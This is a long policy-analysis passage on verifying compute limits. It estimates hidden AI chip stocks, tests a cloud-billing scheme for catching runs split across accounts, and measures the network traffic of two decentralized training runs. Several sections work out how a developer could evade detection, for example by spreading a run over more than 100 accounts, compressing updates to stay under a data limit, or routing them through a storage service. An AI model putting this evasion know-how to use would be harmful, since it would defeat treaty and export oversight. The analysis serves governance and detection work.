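Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but these figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about 25% of the world total, so the total in that unit must be about 20 million. The figures are for the end of 2025 and are already out of date, because Google's supplier Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

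"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, because it estimated each company's holdings and did not follow individual chips. Epoch AI explains that it started from total sales and from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, then divided that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending. This method does not show where the chips are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding xAI's 550,000 and the 850,000 of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, brings the traced chips to 15.7 million, all of them the estimated holdings of seven large American companies.

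Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else. Most of the second group are probably not hidden. Tesla has told investors it has 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI still counts them under "Other". Dozens of smaller cloud companies, which may own most of the rest, need to advertise to find customers. An owner missing from a public dataset may be well known to Nvidia, the tax office and the local utility. The 3.36 million probably include the smuggled chips too, since Epoch AI thinks most of them passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies. Adding 660,000 to the 3.36 million would therefore count them twice.

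Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They show no calculation, but a crude one can produce a similar figure. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 cloud companies of its kind in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing power, those 15 own at most 850,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting these, Tesla's chips and the median estimate of smuggled chips from 3.36 million leaves about 1.7 million for all other cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses, laboratories and universities. If a fifth of those 1.7 million had no identifiable owner, that fifth and the smuggled chips would total about a million.

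So the guess is reasonable but not a firm upper bound, because smuggled chips alone would exceed it at the top of Epoch AI's range. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't rule out a hidden run, since a company with a million declared chips could use some of them for a job it doesn't report.

An analyst could also estimate the number of chips in use from how much AI people use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries this, but the result depends on what share of installed chips is working at any moment. ChinaTalk assumes 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. Each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so this method would not reveal a hidden cluster of 100,000.

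### Universities and small companies

University and company fleets are part of the 1.7 million, which limits how much recent AI hardware they can have. Nobody seems to have a good breakdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of the largest AI clusters, found that governments and universities hold a shrinking share as companies build more.

In principle, small fleets could support a large run. A hundred institutions with 200 H100s each would have 20,000, more than enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But their researchers already use those chips, so each institution would have to give up its own work for months, and its administrators would know why. A government that controls its universities could order them to take part, but it is hard to imagine a private group recruiting them in secret.

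### Consumer graphics cards

Epoch AI's count covers only dedicated AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. These cards, which people buy mainly for video games, can also train AI models, and manufacturers sell tens of millions of them a year.

The best evidence of what volunteers will contribute comes from Folding@home, a project that simulates the movements of proteins on people's home computers. At its peak in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it had about 280,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI, that was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. The total averages about 8.7 trillion operations per second for each GPU, less than 1% of an H100's 16-bit speed. On paper, about 2,500 H100s would match the whole network.

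If 100 million consumer cards are in working order, they would equal about 900,000 H100s at the average speed of Folding@home's GPUs, or 10 million if each had a tenth of an H100's speed, as a good recent card can. The number of cards and their speeds are assumptions, but they suggest that consumer cards have at least as much total computing power as smuggled chips. Folding@home attracted 280,000 GPUs, about 0.3% of 100 million, even though it was a popular cause during a pandemic.

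Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the training compute of GPT-4. This is a useful benchmark for size, but the figure doesn't convert directly to AI training, for several reasons:

- Folding@home gives each computer a separate piece of work, which it can finish and return hours later. Computers training one model have to keep combining their results.
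- With the sixfold waste that Epoch AI extrapolated for 10,000 nodes, the useful total would fall to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 280,000 nodes would presumably do worse.
- The project's speed figure converts work done on GPUs into the operations that an ordinary processor would have needed, and it includes the volunteers' ordinary processors as well.
- Protein simulations need more precise arithmetic than AI training does. Recent cards have special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, so the same number of volunteers could now supply much more computing power for AI than the 2020 figure suggests.

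Memory also limits training on consumer graphics cards. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction and running averages of past corrections. A card with 24 gigabytes can therefore hold about 1.5 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 450 such cards to hold a single copy.

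Developers can get around this by splitting the model among many cards, as the startup Pluralis did when it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers. Traffic between the cards becomes less of a burden relative to computation as models grow, because widening a model's layers increases computation with the square of the width but traffic only in proportion to it. If each participant holds a whole model instead, a typical home connection limits the model's size. At 60 megabits per second, participants could exchange an uncompressed update within ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters. Compression raises this limit considerably.

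Home computers are also unreliable. One that is available for six hours a day contributes a quarter of its capacity. If it holds part of a split model, the machines that depend on it have to wait or find a replacement when its owner switches it off. Epoch AI expects good engineering to solve both this and the bandwidth problem, and sees gathering enough hardware as a more serious difficulty.

The biggest obstacle to a secret run on consumer cards is that so many people own them. A developer who wants 280,000 volunteers has to recruit them publicly, and any volunteer can tell the authorities. Buying the cards avoids that problem but leaves purchase records. If each card ran at a tenth of an H100's speed, replacing 14,600 H100s would take about 146,000 cards. At 300 watts each, they would draw about 44 megawatts, three times as much as the H100s. Consumer cards are therefore a poor choice for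 a large hidden run at one site. They are more worrying for a rule with a low threshold that counts only dedicated AI chips, because a developer could exceed the threshold with hardware the rule doesn't cover.

### Where purchase records stop

A chip usually passes from its manufacturer to a server maker, then perhaps through a distributor, and finally to the company that installs it. Each seller knows its own customer but may know little about the next one. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, so its figures for how many chips will go to each large buyer are partly estimates.

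The server maker's records can reveal more. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Comparing its orders with its floor space and electricity supply could have raised suspicion without the need to track individual chips.

Customs records cover every declared shipment, but the product codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers, as World Trade Atlas explains. Comparing two countries' records can reveal billions of dollars of missing servers, as it did with Malaysia, but it would not reveal one developer's purchase of a thousand H100s. At $30,000 each, those chips would be about 1% of the Malaysian discrepancy. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Such monitoring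 would be more useful to an inspector than totals by product code, if officials also checked where the servers went next.

Some very small purchases have nevertheless come to light. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Suppliers had included them in much larger contracts. It also found 50 diverted shipments in Asian trade data, worth about $270,000 each on average. These are the purchases for which the known cases give a size:

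| Purchase | Size | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted | $2.5 billion | Criminal investigation |
| A broker's order for a Chinese appliance company | 2,400 chips, $120 million | Large enough to trigger an Nvidia inspection |
| Orders placed with one Chinese dealer | 200 to 300 chips each | The dealer told a reporter |
| Diverted shipments that C4ADS found | About $270,000 each | Trade records named the chips |
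| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | 56 chips in total, $1.7 million | Government records named the chips |

Only the order for 2,400 chips stood out because of its size. The smaller purchases came to light because a document named the chip or somebody talked. This limited evidence suggests that an order of a few hundred chips attracts little attention, while one of a few thousand may prompt a visit. At the speeds assumed earlier, 2,400 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so checking only orders of that size would do little to enforce a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. The visit was also a limited check, since Nvidia's staff came to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted to China.

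Regulators can improve on this by adding up purchases instead of judging each order separately. A supplier's accounts will show the total if one company buys all the chips for a run at a hundred sites, but if a hundred companies buy them, regulators also need ownership records that link the buyers. C4ADS found that even Megaspeed, which reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, had an opaque ownership structure with possible ties to China.

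A treaty verifier may not have access to these accounts. The United States can demand Nvidia's sales records wherever the chips went, but it has no such power over Huawei, which by Epoch AI's estimate overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China. Federal Reserve staff already treat public figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds because so much data is missing (Federal Reserve, 2026). Unless a treaty gives verifiers access to Huawei's records or creates a shared chip registry, American purchase records will cover a shrinking share of the computing power China could use for a hidden run.

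## Detecting a run split across cloud accounts

A developer who rents chips leaves no purchase record, but the cloud company that owns them bills for every hour of use. To catch a split run from these billing records, someone has to notice that several jobs, perhaps under different accounts and at different companies, add up to one. Seferis and Fist, whose proposal appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that this is probably feasible. They compare splitting a run, or "compute structuring", to breaking a large payment into several small ones so that the bank doesn't have to report any of them.

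### Jobs in sequence, jobs in parallel and disguised jobs

The simplest way to split a run is in sequence. The developer trains a model for a while, saves the half-trained parameters and continues from them in a new job, possibly with another account or provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most economically feasible form of splitting because it barely changes the technical work.

The jobs can also run in parallel, with each account hosting one node of a distributed run. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication training has made this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

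A developer may also disguise training as other work, such as answering users' requests or forecasting the weather. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can only add activity to a job and can't remove the computation and traffic that training needs, so a provider that checks whether jobs exceed certain minimums will still detect it. This argument is good for computation but weaker for traffic, because low-communication methods change how training works so that it needs less traffic.

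### Five assumptions

The proposal depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced of its time.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names.
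5. The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of the data in the second assumption. Seferis and Fist say that only part of the reporting in the fourth exists, and that the main obstacle to the rest is political. The fifth sets a modest standard of success, under which monitoring works if it forces a developer to spread a run over three years or more, because the model will be out of date when it is finished. They reason from these assumptions and report no test on real cloud records or a real split run.

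### Labelling each job

Their first algorithm examines one job at a time:

1. Identify the customer and ask what the job is for. If the customer declares that it is training, label it "training".
2. Otherwise, work out the job's total FLOP, its average FLOP/s and the speed of the links between its servers.
3. Compare these with three thresholds, called C, R and B.
4. If all three values reach their thresholds, label the job "training". If only one or two do, label it "potentially training". If none does, label it "non-training".

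Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP for C, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which a US executive order, since repealed, required developers to report a run. They would set R low enough that training a frontier model at that rate takes three to four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, R would be about 10^18 FLOP/s, which 1,000 to 1,300 H100s can deliver at 40% of their 8-bit speed. B corresponds to the speed of the best connections between chips.

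The algorithm will flag many honest customers because one high value is enough to raise suspicion. About 146 H100s running for 100 days reach 10^24 FLOP whether they are training a model or serving a chatbot. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have run more than 130,000 jobs of that size at once. Seferis and Fist think false alarms are tolerable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training, but far more can pay for a job one hundredth as large.

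A provider could shorten the list by measuring what the chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine standard readings from Nvidia chips every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 recordings of 162 jobs on nine chip models. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and mislabelled about 3% of the other work as training. Training is hard to disguise because it takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same text, and the extra computation uses energy.

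On machines with several chips, the software caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when its examples did not include that type of disguise. It did worse against people who had studied an earlier version, catching 43% to 87% of their unfamiliar disguises.

These results support the part of the proposal that deals with single jobs, at least on small machines with no more than eight chips. They also depend on honest readings, which a cloud company can usually count on when a customer is only renting its machines. If the cloud company itself might be hiding something, a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware. The tests do not show whether two machines are training the same model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classification also becomes less accurate when a run is split across providers.

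### Adding the jobs together

The second algorithm starts with one customer's ID and a list of that customer's jobs. For every period between the start of the earliest job and the end of the latest, it does the following:

1. Collect the jobs that the first algorithm identified as possible training.
2. Find jobs that follow one another and add up their FLOP. Flag the customer for inspection if the sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the sum divided by the combined time reaches R.
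3. Find jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, D. Add up their FLOP and apply the same tests.
4. Do the same for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.

Step 2 requires no evidence that the jobs are related. A company that trains ten separate models in a row could therefore be inspected and would have to show that they are separate. Taken literally, the algorithm also checks every subset of the jobs, and 30 jobs have more than a billion subsets. A working version would need a shortcut, such as linking the jobs that exchange data and adding up each linked group.

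### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and divides the work equally. The table shows how each job would compare with a C of 10^24 FLOP and an R of 10^18 FLOP/s, ignoring the computation that splitting wastes:

| Division of the run | FLOP per job | FLOP/s per job | Reaches C? | Reaches R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 accounts in parallel | 5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^17 | Yes | No |
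| 200 accounts in parallel | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^16 | No | No |
| 200 half-day jobs in sequence | 5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^19 | No | Yes |
| About 2,000 nodes of 16 H100s | 5 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^15 | No | No |

With 20 accounts, each account's total computation is enough on its own to flag it. With more than 100, each account stays below 10^24 FLOP and isn't flagged by its total. In practice, the limit would be somewhat higher than 100 accounts, because splitting a run requires extra computation and because Seferis and Fist count the operations the chips could theoretically perform, which is more than the chips achieve. A node of 16 H100s would need years to reach the flag, since in 100 days it performs about 5 × 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or 10^23 with 8-bit.

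The rate test works well against jobs run in sequence, because each half-day job is small but uses the full set of chips and so runs at about twelve times R. The test is much weaker against parallel jobs. 200 jobs running side by side have 200 times the rate of one, yet Seferis and Fist propose the same R for single jobs as for combined ones, on the grounds that rates, unlike totals, do not add together. That holds only for jobs in sequence. A provider would have to lower R a great deal to catch parallel jobs individually, and accept more false alarms.

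Link speed could reveal even the smallest nodes in the table. Sixteen H100s normally occupy two servers, and if a fast data-centre link joins them, the job may reach B and count as "potentially training" despite its size. But fast links are standard in AI clusters, so many other jobs would get the same label. A provider would then need something like Rahman and Tajdari's software to identify the ones that are training.

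The data-exchange test is the one aimed directly at distributed runs, and it depends heavily on the chosen limit, D. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reducing the result by "few orders of magnitude" for safety. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each and 235,000 updates, the product is about 315,000 terabytes. Dividing by 1,000 gives a D of 315 terabytes. A node that synchronised every 500 steps would exceed that limit by sending about 630 terabytes, but if it compressed each number to 4 bits, it would send only about 160 and stay under the limit. Dividing by 10,000 instead would catch both cases, but an honest customer could exceed the resulting limit of about 32 terabytes by copying out three or four full backups of a model that size.

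A provider can dismiss traffic as a backup if it knows that the data went to a storage service and not to another training job. Identifying the destination is easy inside one company's network but harder when the other end belongs to someone else. If the nodes synchronise through a central server, they may not contact each other at all, and investigators would have to look for a destination that several jobs share.

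Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if nodes could train while exchanging almost no data. They also expect the regular timing of updates to reveal a run, but that depends on how visible these exchanges are on the open internet.

### Pooling the records

Suppose one customer holds the 20 accounts, four at each of five providers. Each provider sees 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the legal threshold in the example, and has no reason to report a violation. The total of 10^26 FLOP appears only when the providers' records are combined. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz suggest that a government programme for sharing information between providers could stop a developer from dividing a run among them. Without such sharing, Kryś and colleagues expect parallel structuring to be difficult to detect.

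Pooling helps only if the providers can tell that they have the same customer. If 20 companies with the same owner each open one account, the second algorithm runs 20 times and finds 5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Providers would have to know who ultimately owns each company, which requires much more than checking a name and a credit card. If they replace names with identifiers to protect privacy, as Seferis and Fist suggest, they must also all assign the same identifier to the same customer, or one customer will look like five.

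Small jobs are a further problem because, under the fourth assumption, providers report only large ones. None of the 200 parallel accounts would have a large enough total or rate of computation to enter the pool. A central body could ask providers to report smaller jobs too, but it would then be collecting records on many more businesses.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that treaty verifiers start with the more cautious assumption that a single actor may be coordinating all of a provider's customers. Under that assumption, the second algorithm would drop the customer ID and link jobs only by the data they exchange. It could then find a run split across 20 company names, but it would need traffic records from everyone.

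### Are there fewer than ten providers?

Whether the first assumption holds depends on the size of the run. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 146,000 H100s, and only a handful of companies rent out that many. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even if it were spread across several sites.

A run of 10^26 FLOP requires 14,600 H100s, and more companies have that many. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all have far more. CoreWeave has 850,000 H100-equivalents. If the 15 next-largest cloud companies of its kind in the United States and Europe together have even half as many, they average 28,000 each, almost twice what the run requires. The number of providers with enough chips would then probably exceed ten, even without counting Chinese ones, whose records an American regulator may not be able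 to get.

Seferis and Fist say the precise number isn't important, and a reporting scheme could handle 20 companies as well as ten. The bigger problem is that a split run doesn't need providers big enough to host the whole run. A hundredth of a 10^26 run takes about 146 H100s, which dozens of smaller cloud companies could presumably supply. A scheme that covered only the largest providers would miss those companies.

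Resale makes the market even harder to monitor. Some companies rent chips in bulk and rent them out again, and online marketplaces offer machines that belong to many owners. The company operating the hardware may know only the reseller, and the reseller, who knows the customer, may not know what the machines are doing. There seems to be no reliable public count of how much computing power is resold, so it is hard to judge how large a gap in monitoring this leaves.

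The scheme does not cover privately owned chips. Meta and xAI can train on their own hardware, with no independent provider to report them. A regulator would have to make the developer report its own runs, which is feasible for well-known companies. A developer who combined smuggled chips with rented ones would leave cloud records of only part of the run.

### What providers have to do in late 2026

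American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so US law largely determines whether the assumptions about identity checks and reporting hold. No US rule in force appears to require cloud providers in general to identify their customers in order to detect split runs, or to pool records of those customers' jobs.

The closest attempt is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, proposed in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the companies would also have had to tell the government about any transaction with a foreign person that they knew could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious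 cyber activity. The law firm notes that "knowledge" would have included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to investigate.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal since. The proposal drew on two executive orders, and the government rescinded the one on AI in January 2025. Even if adopted, the rule would not have covered American customers.

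Two narrower rules from 2026 do require customer checks. In January, the bureau published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which sets conditions for exporting certain chips to China and Macau. In the text released by the Federal Register, one condition is that the recipient screen its customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

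The second rule took effect on 19 November. Until then, US export controls had not barred overseas data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to opinions from 2009 and 2014 in which the bureau held that supplying cloud computing power was not an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for chips in overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly.

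Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, enough for 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is five times the flagging threshold Seferis and Fist suggest, but well below 10^26 FLOP.

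The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This resembles the second algorithm's treatment of parallel jobs and should make it harder for one operator to divide a customer's work among its own buildings. The rule's effect is less clear if a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and connects them over the internet. Neither operator would exceed the threshold alone, and the bureau's summary of the rule mentions no duty to compare records. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which are accepted until 19 January 2027.

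Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest filling some of these gaps by auditing how much computing power each cloud provider supplies to each customer. They rate such audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and think the audits could begin within about a year. The bureau already requires some approved overseas data centres to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year, but these inventories don't show what customers did with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald would rely heavily on private auditors because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology.

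Another objection to customer checks is that they are incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy, a view that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. This objection would be stronger against pooling everyone's traffic records than against identifying only the largest customers. For now, an American developer who splits a run among cloud companies in the United States falls outside both 2026 rules.

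## What INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B sent over the internet

A developer who owns the chips at every site leaves no cloud records, but the sites still have to exchange updates over lines that others own. The teams behind two public runs have published enough detail to work out how much traffic this produces. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in late 2024, and Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on a permissionless network. Neither team tried to hide its run, so both show what undisguised traffic looks like.

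### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 ran on up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each, in North America, Europe and Asia. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that each node trained alone for 100 steps, about 38 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. The nodes rounded every number in an update to one byte (8 bits), so an update for 10 billion parameters was about 10 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that the exchange took 7 minutes. Sending 10 gigabytes in that time requires about 190 megabits per second, which averages to about 30 megabits per second over the whole 45-minute cycle.

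These figures would be right if every node sent its update once, to a central server. INTELLECT-1's nodes instead formed a ring and added up their updates as follows:

1. Each node divides its update into 14 pieces.
2. It sends one piece to the next node in the ring, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on.
3. After 13 passes, each node holds the finished total for one piece.
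4. The nodes send the finished pieces around the ring in another 13 passes, until every node has all 14.

Each node therefore sends 26 pieces of about 0.7 gigabytes, or 18.6 gigabytes in total, and receives the same amount. This nearly doubles the first estimate of the data rate in each direction, to about 350 megabits per second during the exchange and 55 on average.

The median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were in Asia as well. Some of the global exchanges took about twice the median. An American provider might therefore have seen a burst of more than a gigabit per second for under two minutes, while the same amount of data took nearly eight minutes in the global run. The average data rate over the full cycle hardly changes, because the volume is about the same.

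The run took roughly 93,000 steps, so there were about 930 exchanges. A node that took part from beginning to end would have sent around 17 terabytes in 42 days, far less than conventional training would have required. If the nodes had exchanged full 32-bit corrections after every step, each would have had to send about 26 gigabits per second continuously. Rounding the numbers reduced the traffic by a factor of four, and exchanging only every 100 steps reduced it by another factor of 100.

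### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, but its nodes sent much smaller updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146. Converting this factor into gigabytes requires knowing whether the uncompressed updates were counted as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

A Covenant-72B node divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number it sends takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, the block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, which is 146 times as many. At 16 bits per number, it would take only 73 times as many. The team therefore calculated its 146-fold compression from 32 bits per number, as templarresearch does in *Introducing PULSELoCo*, a later post about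 Covenant's methods. An uncompressed update would be 288 gigabytes, and a compressed one is about 2 gigabytes.

Each of Covenant's nodes received much more data than it sent, because it downloaded every other node's update separately. The nodes exchanged these updates through an online storage service run by Cloudflare. At most 20 nodes contributed to a round, so a node would download up to 19 updates, or 37 gigabytes. With the average of 16.9 contributors, it would download about 31 gigabytes. If each node had instead downloaded a single uncompressed average of the updates, it would have received 288 gigabytes, so with 20 contributors compression reduced the downloads only about eightfold.

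Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. To fit a full exchange into 70 seconds, a node would have to upload at about 225 megabits per second and download at 4.3 gigabits per second. Averaged over the whole round, it would upload at 12 megabits per second and download at about 240.

These burst speeds don't match the ones the team reports, which are no more than 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that these limits and the 70 seconds come from measurements on a test node. At those speeds, a node could send about 1 gigabyte in 70 seconds and receive 4.4, but the compression method implies that it would send 2 gigabytes and receive 37. Downloading 37 gigabytes at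 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, leaving the node computing only two-thirds of the time. Writing the positions more compactly would not explain the difference, since even the theoretical minimum leaves 1.3 gigabytes to send and 25 to receive.

Perhaps the nodes did some downloading outside the 70 seconds, or the test node did not fetch every update. A recording of one participant's traffic would settle this, but the team does not seem to have published one. The averages are more reliable than the burst speeds because they depend only on the size of the updates and the length of the round.

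### Compared with ordinary connections

The table compares both runs with the connections they might use. The home speeds are April 2026 averages from the speed-testing company Ookla, which Rahman cites.

| | Sending (Mbit/s) | Receiving (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 node, during an exchange | 350 | 350 |
| INTELLECT-1 node, average | 55 | 55 |
| Covenant-72B node, during an exchange | 225 | 4,300 |
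| Covenant-72B node, average | 12 | 240 |
| Average US home connection | 57 | 310 |
| Average Chinese home connection | 47 | 207 |
| One link in a modern data centre | 400,000 | 400,000 |

Traffic from either run would be easy to overlook in a data centre. An INTELLECT-1 exchange would use less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 400-gigabit-per-second link, and a Covenant-72B exchange about a hundredth. If the line leaving the building has a similar capacity and many customers share it, the exchange would add little to the total traffic.

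The traffic would be much more noticeable at a house. INTELLECT-1's average would nearly fill an American home's upload capacity and exceed a Chinese home's. Covenant-72B's uploads would fit easily, but its downloads would take up most of the American home's download capacity and exceed the Chinese home's. Most households also use far less than the capacity that speed tests measure. A home with INTELLECT-1's average traffic would upload about 18 terabytes a month, and one with Covenant-72B's would download nearly 80. A provider that looked at its heaviest users would find both homes. But a server with eight H100s or newer chips draws at least 8 kilowatts and is more likely to be at a business address, where a fast line and heavy traffic are less surprising.

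As more nodes join a ring, the amount each one sends levels off at twice the size of the update, but in Covenant's design each node's downloads grow with the number of contributors. With 100 contributors and the same model, a node would receive about 195 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of 1.2 gigabits per second. A much larger run would probably have to combine updates before distributing them, which would reduce traffic at most sites but concentrate it at the sites that combined them.

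### What network operators can record

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its size, the time it was sent or the network addresses at either end. How much of this information an observer can see depends on where they are in the network.

A node's internet provider can record when each transfer starts and ends, how much data moves and which address is at the other end. An INTELLECT-1 node would send most of its data to one neighbour in the ring and receive most from another, so an investigator could in principle follow the ring from node to node. But all the nodes were connected through a virtual private network (VPN), because the communication software required private addresses. The VPN company's own servers carried some of the traffic, and for that traffic the provider would see a server's address instead of the next node's.

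The provider would also see smaller signals. INTELLECT-1's nodes sent a "heartbeat" message to a shared server every two seconds to show that they were still running. A new node spent 30 to 60 minutes downloading the current model from another participant. Many ordinary programs also send regular messages to a server, so the heartbeat is probably more useful for linking known nodes than for finding unknown ones.

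Internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, offer a wider but less complete view. They can record only the traffic that crosses their equipment, and they commonly keep a small sample of the packets into which computers divide data. That sample may be enough to reveal a large transfer. INTELLECT-1's 18.6 gigabytes would take about 13 million packets of typical size, so an exchange point that kept one packet in 10,000 would record about 1,300. But traffic between two nodes may never cross an exchange point if they use the same provider or their providers connect directly.

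Intelligence agencies may be able to combine records from several networks and international cables. This would help them notice that sites in different countries become active at the same time, which no single provider could see. Agencies rarely publish what they can detect, so it is hard to know how well they could do this for AI training.

Cloudflare could see more of Covenant-72B's training run than any other company. A node's provider would see only that a customer was exchanging data with Cloudflare's very popular storage service. Cloudflare could see that about 20 parties were uploading files of the same size every 21 minutes and then downloading one another's. Investigators who assume that traffic to a storage service is just a backup would miss a run designed this way, even though the storage company has records that link its nodes. An American regulator could subpoena those records,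 but a treaty verifier would need the cooperation of the storage company or its government. Covenant-72B itself was easier to investigate because its network kept public records of who took part.

### Innocent traffic and false alarms

Many organisations move large amounts of encrypted data on a schedule. A company may copy its databases to a second office every hour, which looks like INTELLECT-1's traffic because large volumes pass repeatedly between the same two addresses. Security cameras upload video, laboratories share measurements, and film studios send footage to editors. Covenant-72B's pattern of small uploads and large downloads is common among people who stream video or install software, but few of them download 37 gigabytes every 21 minutes.

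Even an accurate detector could be impractical because there are so many innocent connections. Suppose a country has 10 million business connections, of which 100 belong to a hidden run. A detector that finds 90% of the run's connections and wrongly flags one innocent connection in a thousand would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged connections would belong to the run. For nine out of ten alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent connection in a million.

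Looking for groups of connections that become active together might help, but it would also flag many innocent ones. Ten million connections form about 50 trillion pairs, so if one innocent pair in a billion appeared synchronised, there would be 50,000 false matches. Some innocent connections really are synchronised, such as those of supermarket branches that send sales figures to headquarters at the same time. Investigators could shorten the list by comparing only connections that exchange data or use the same server, but a great many would remain if that server belonged to a popular storage service.

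Traffic is more useful once inspectors have a list of suspicious sites. If power records and chip sales had narrowed the search to 5,000 buildings that included all 100 nodes, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce only about five false alarms alongside the 90 correct detections. Traffic records could then help with attribution by showing which other addresses a known node communicates with.

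### The dispute over recognising a run

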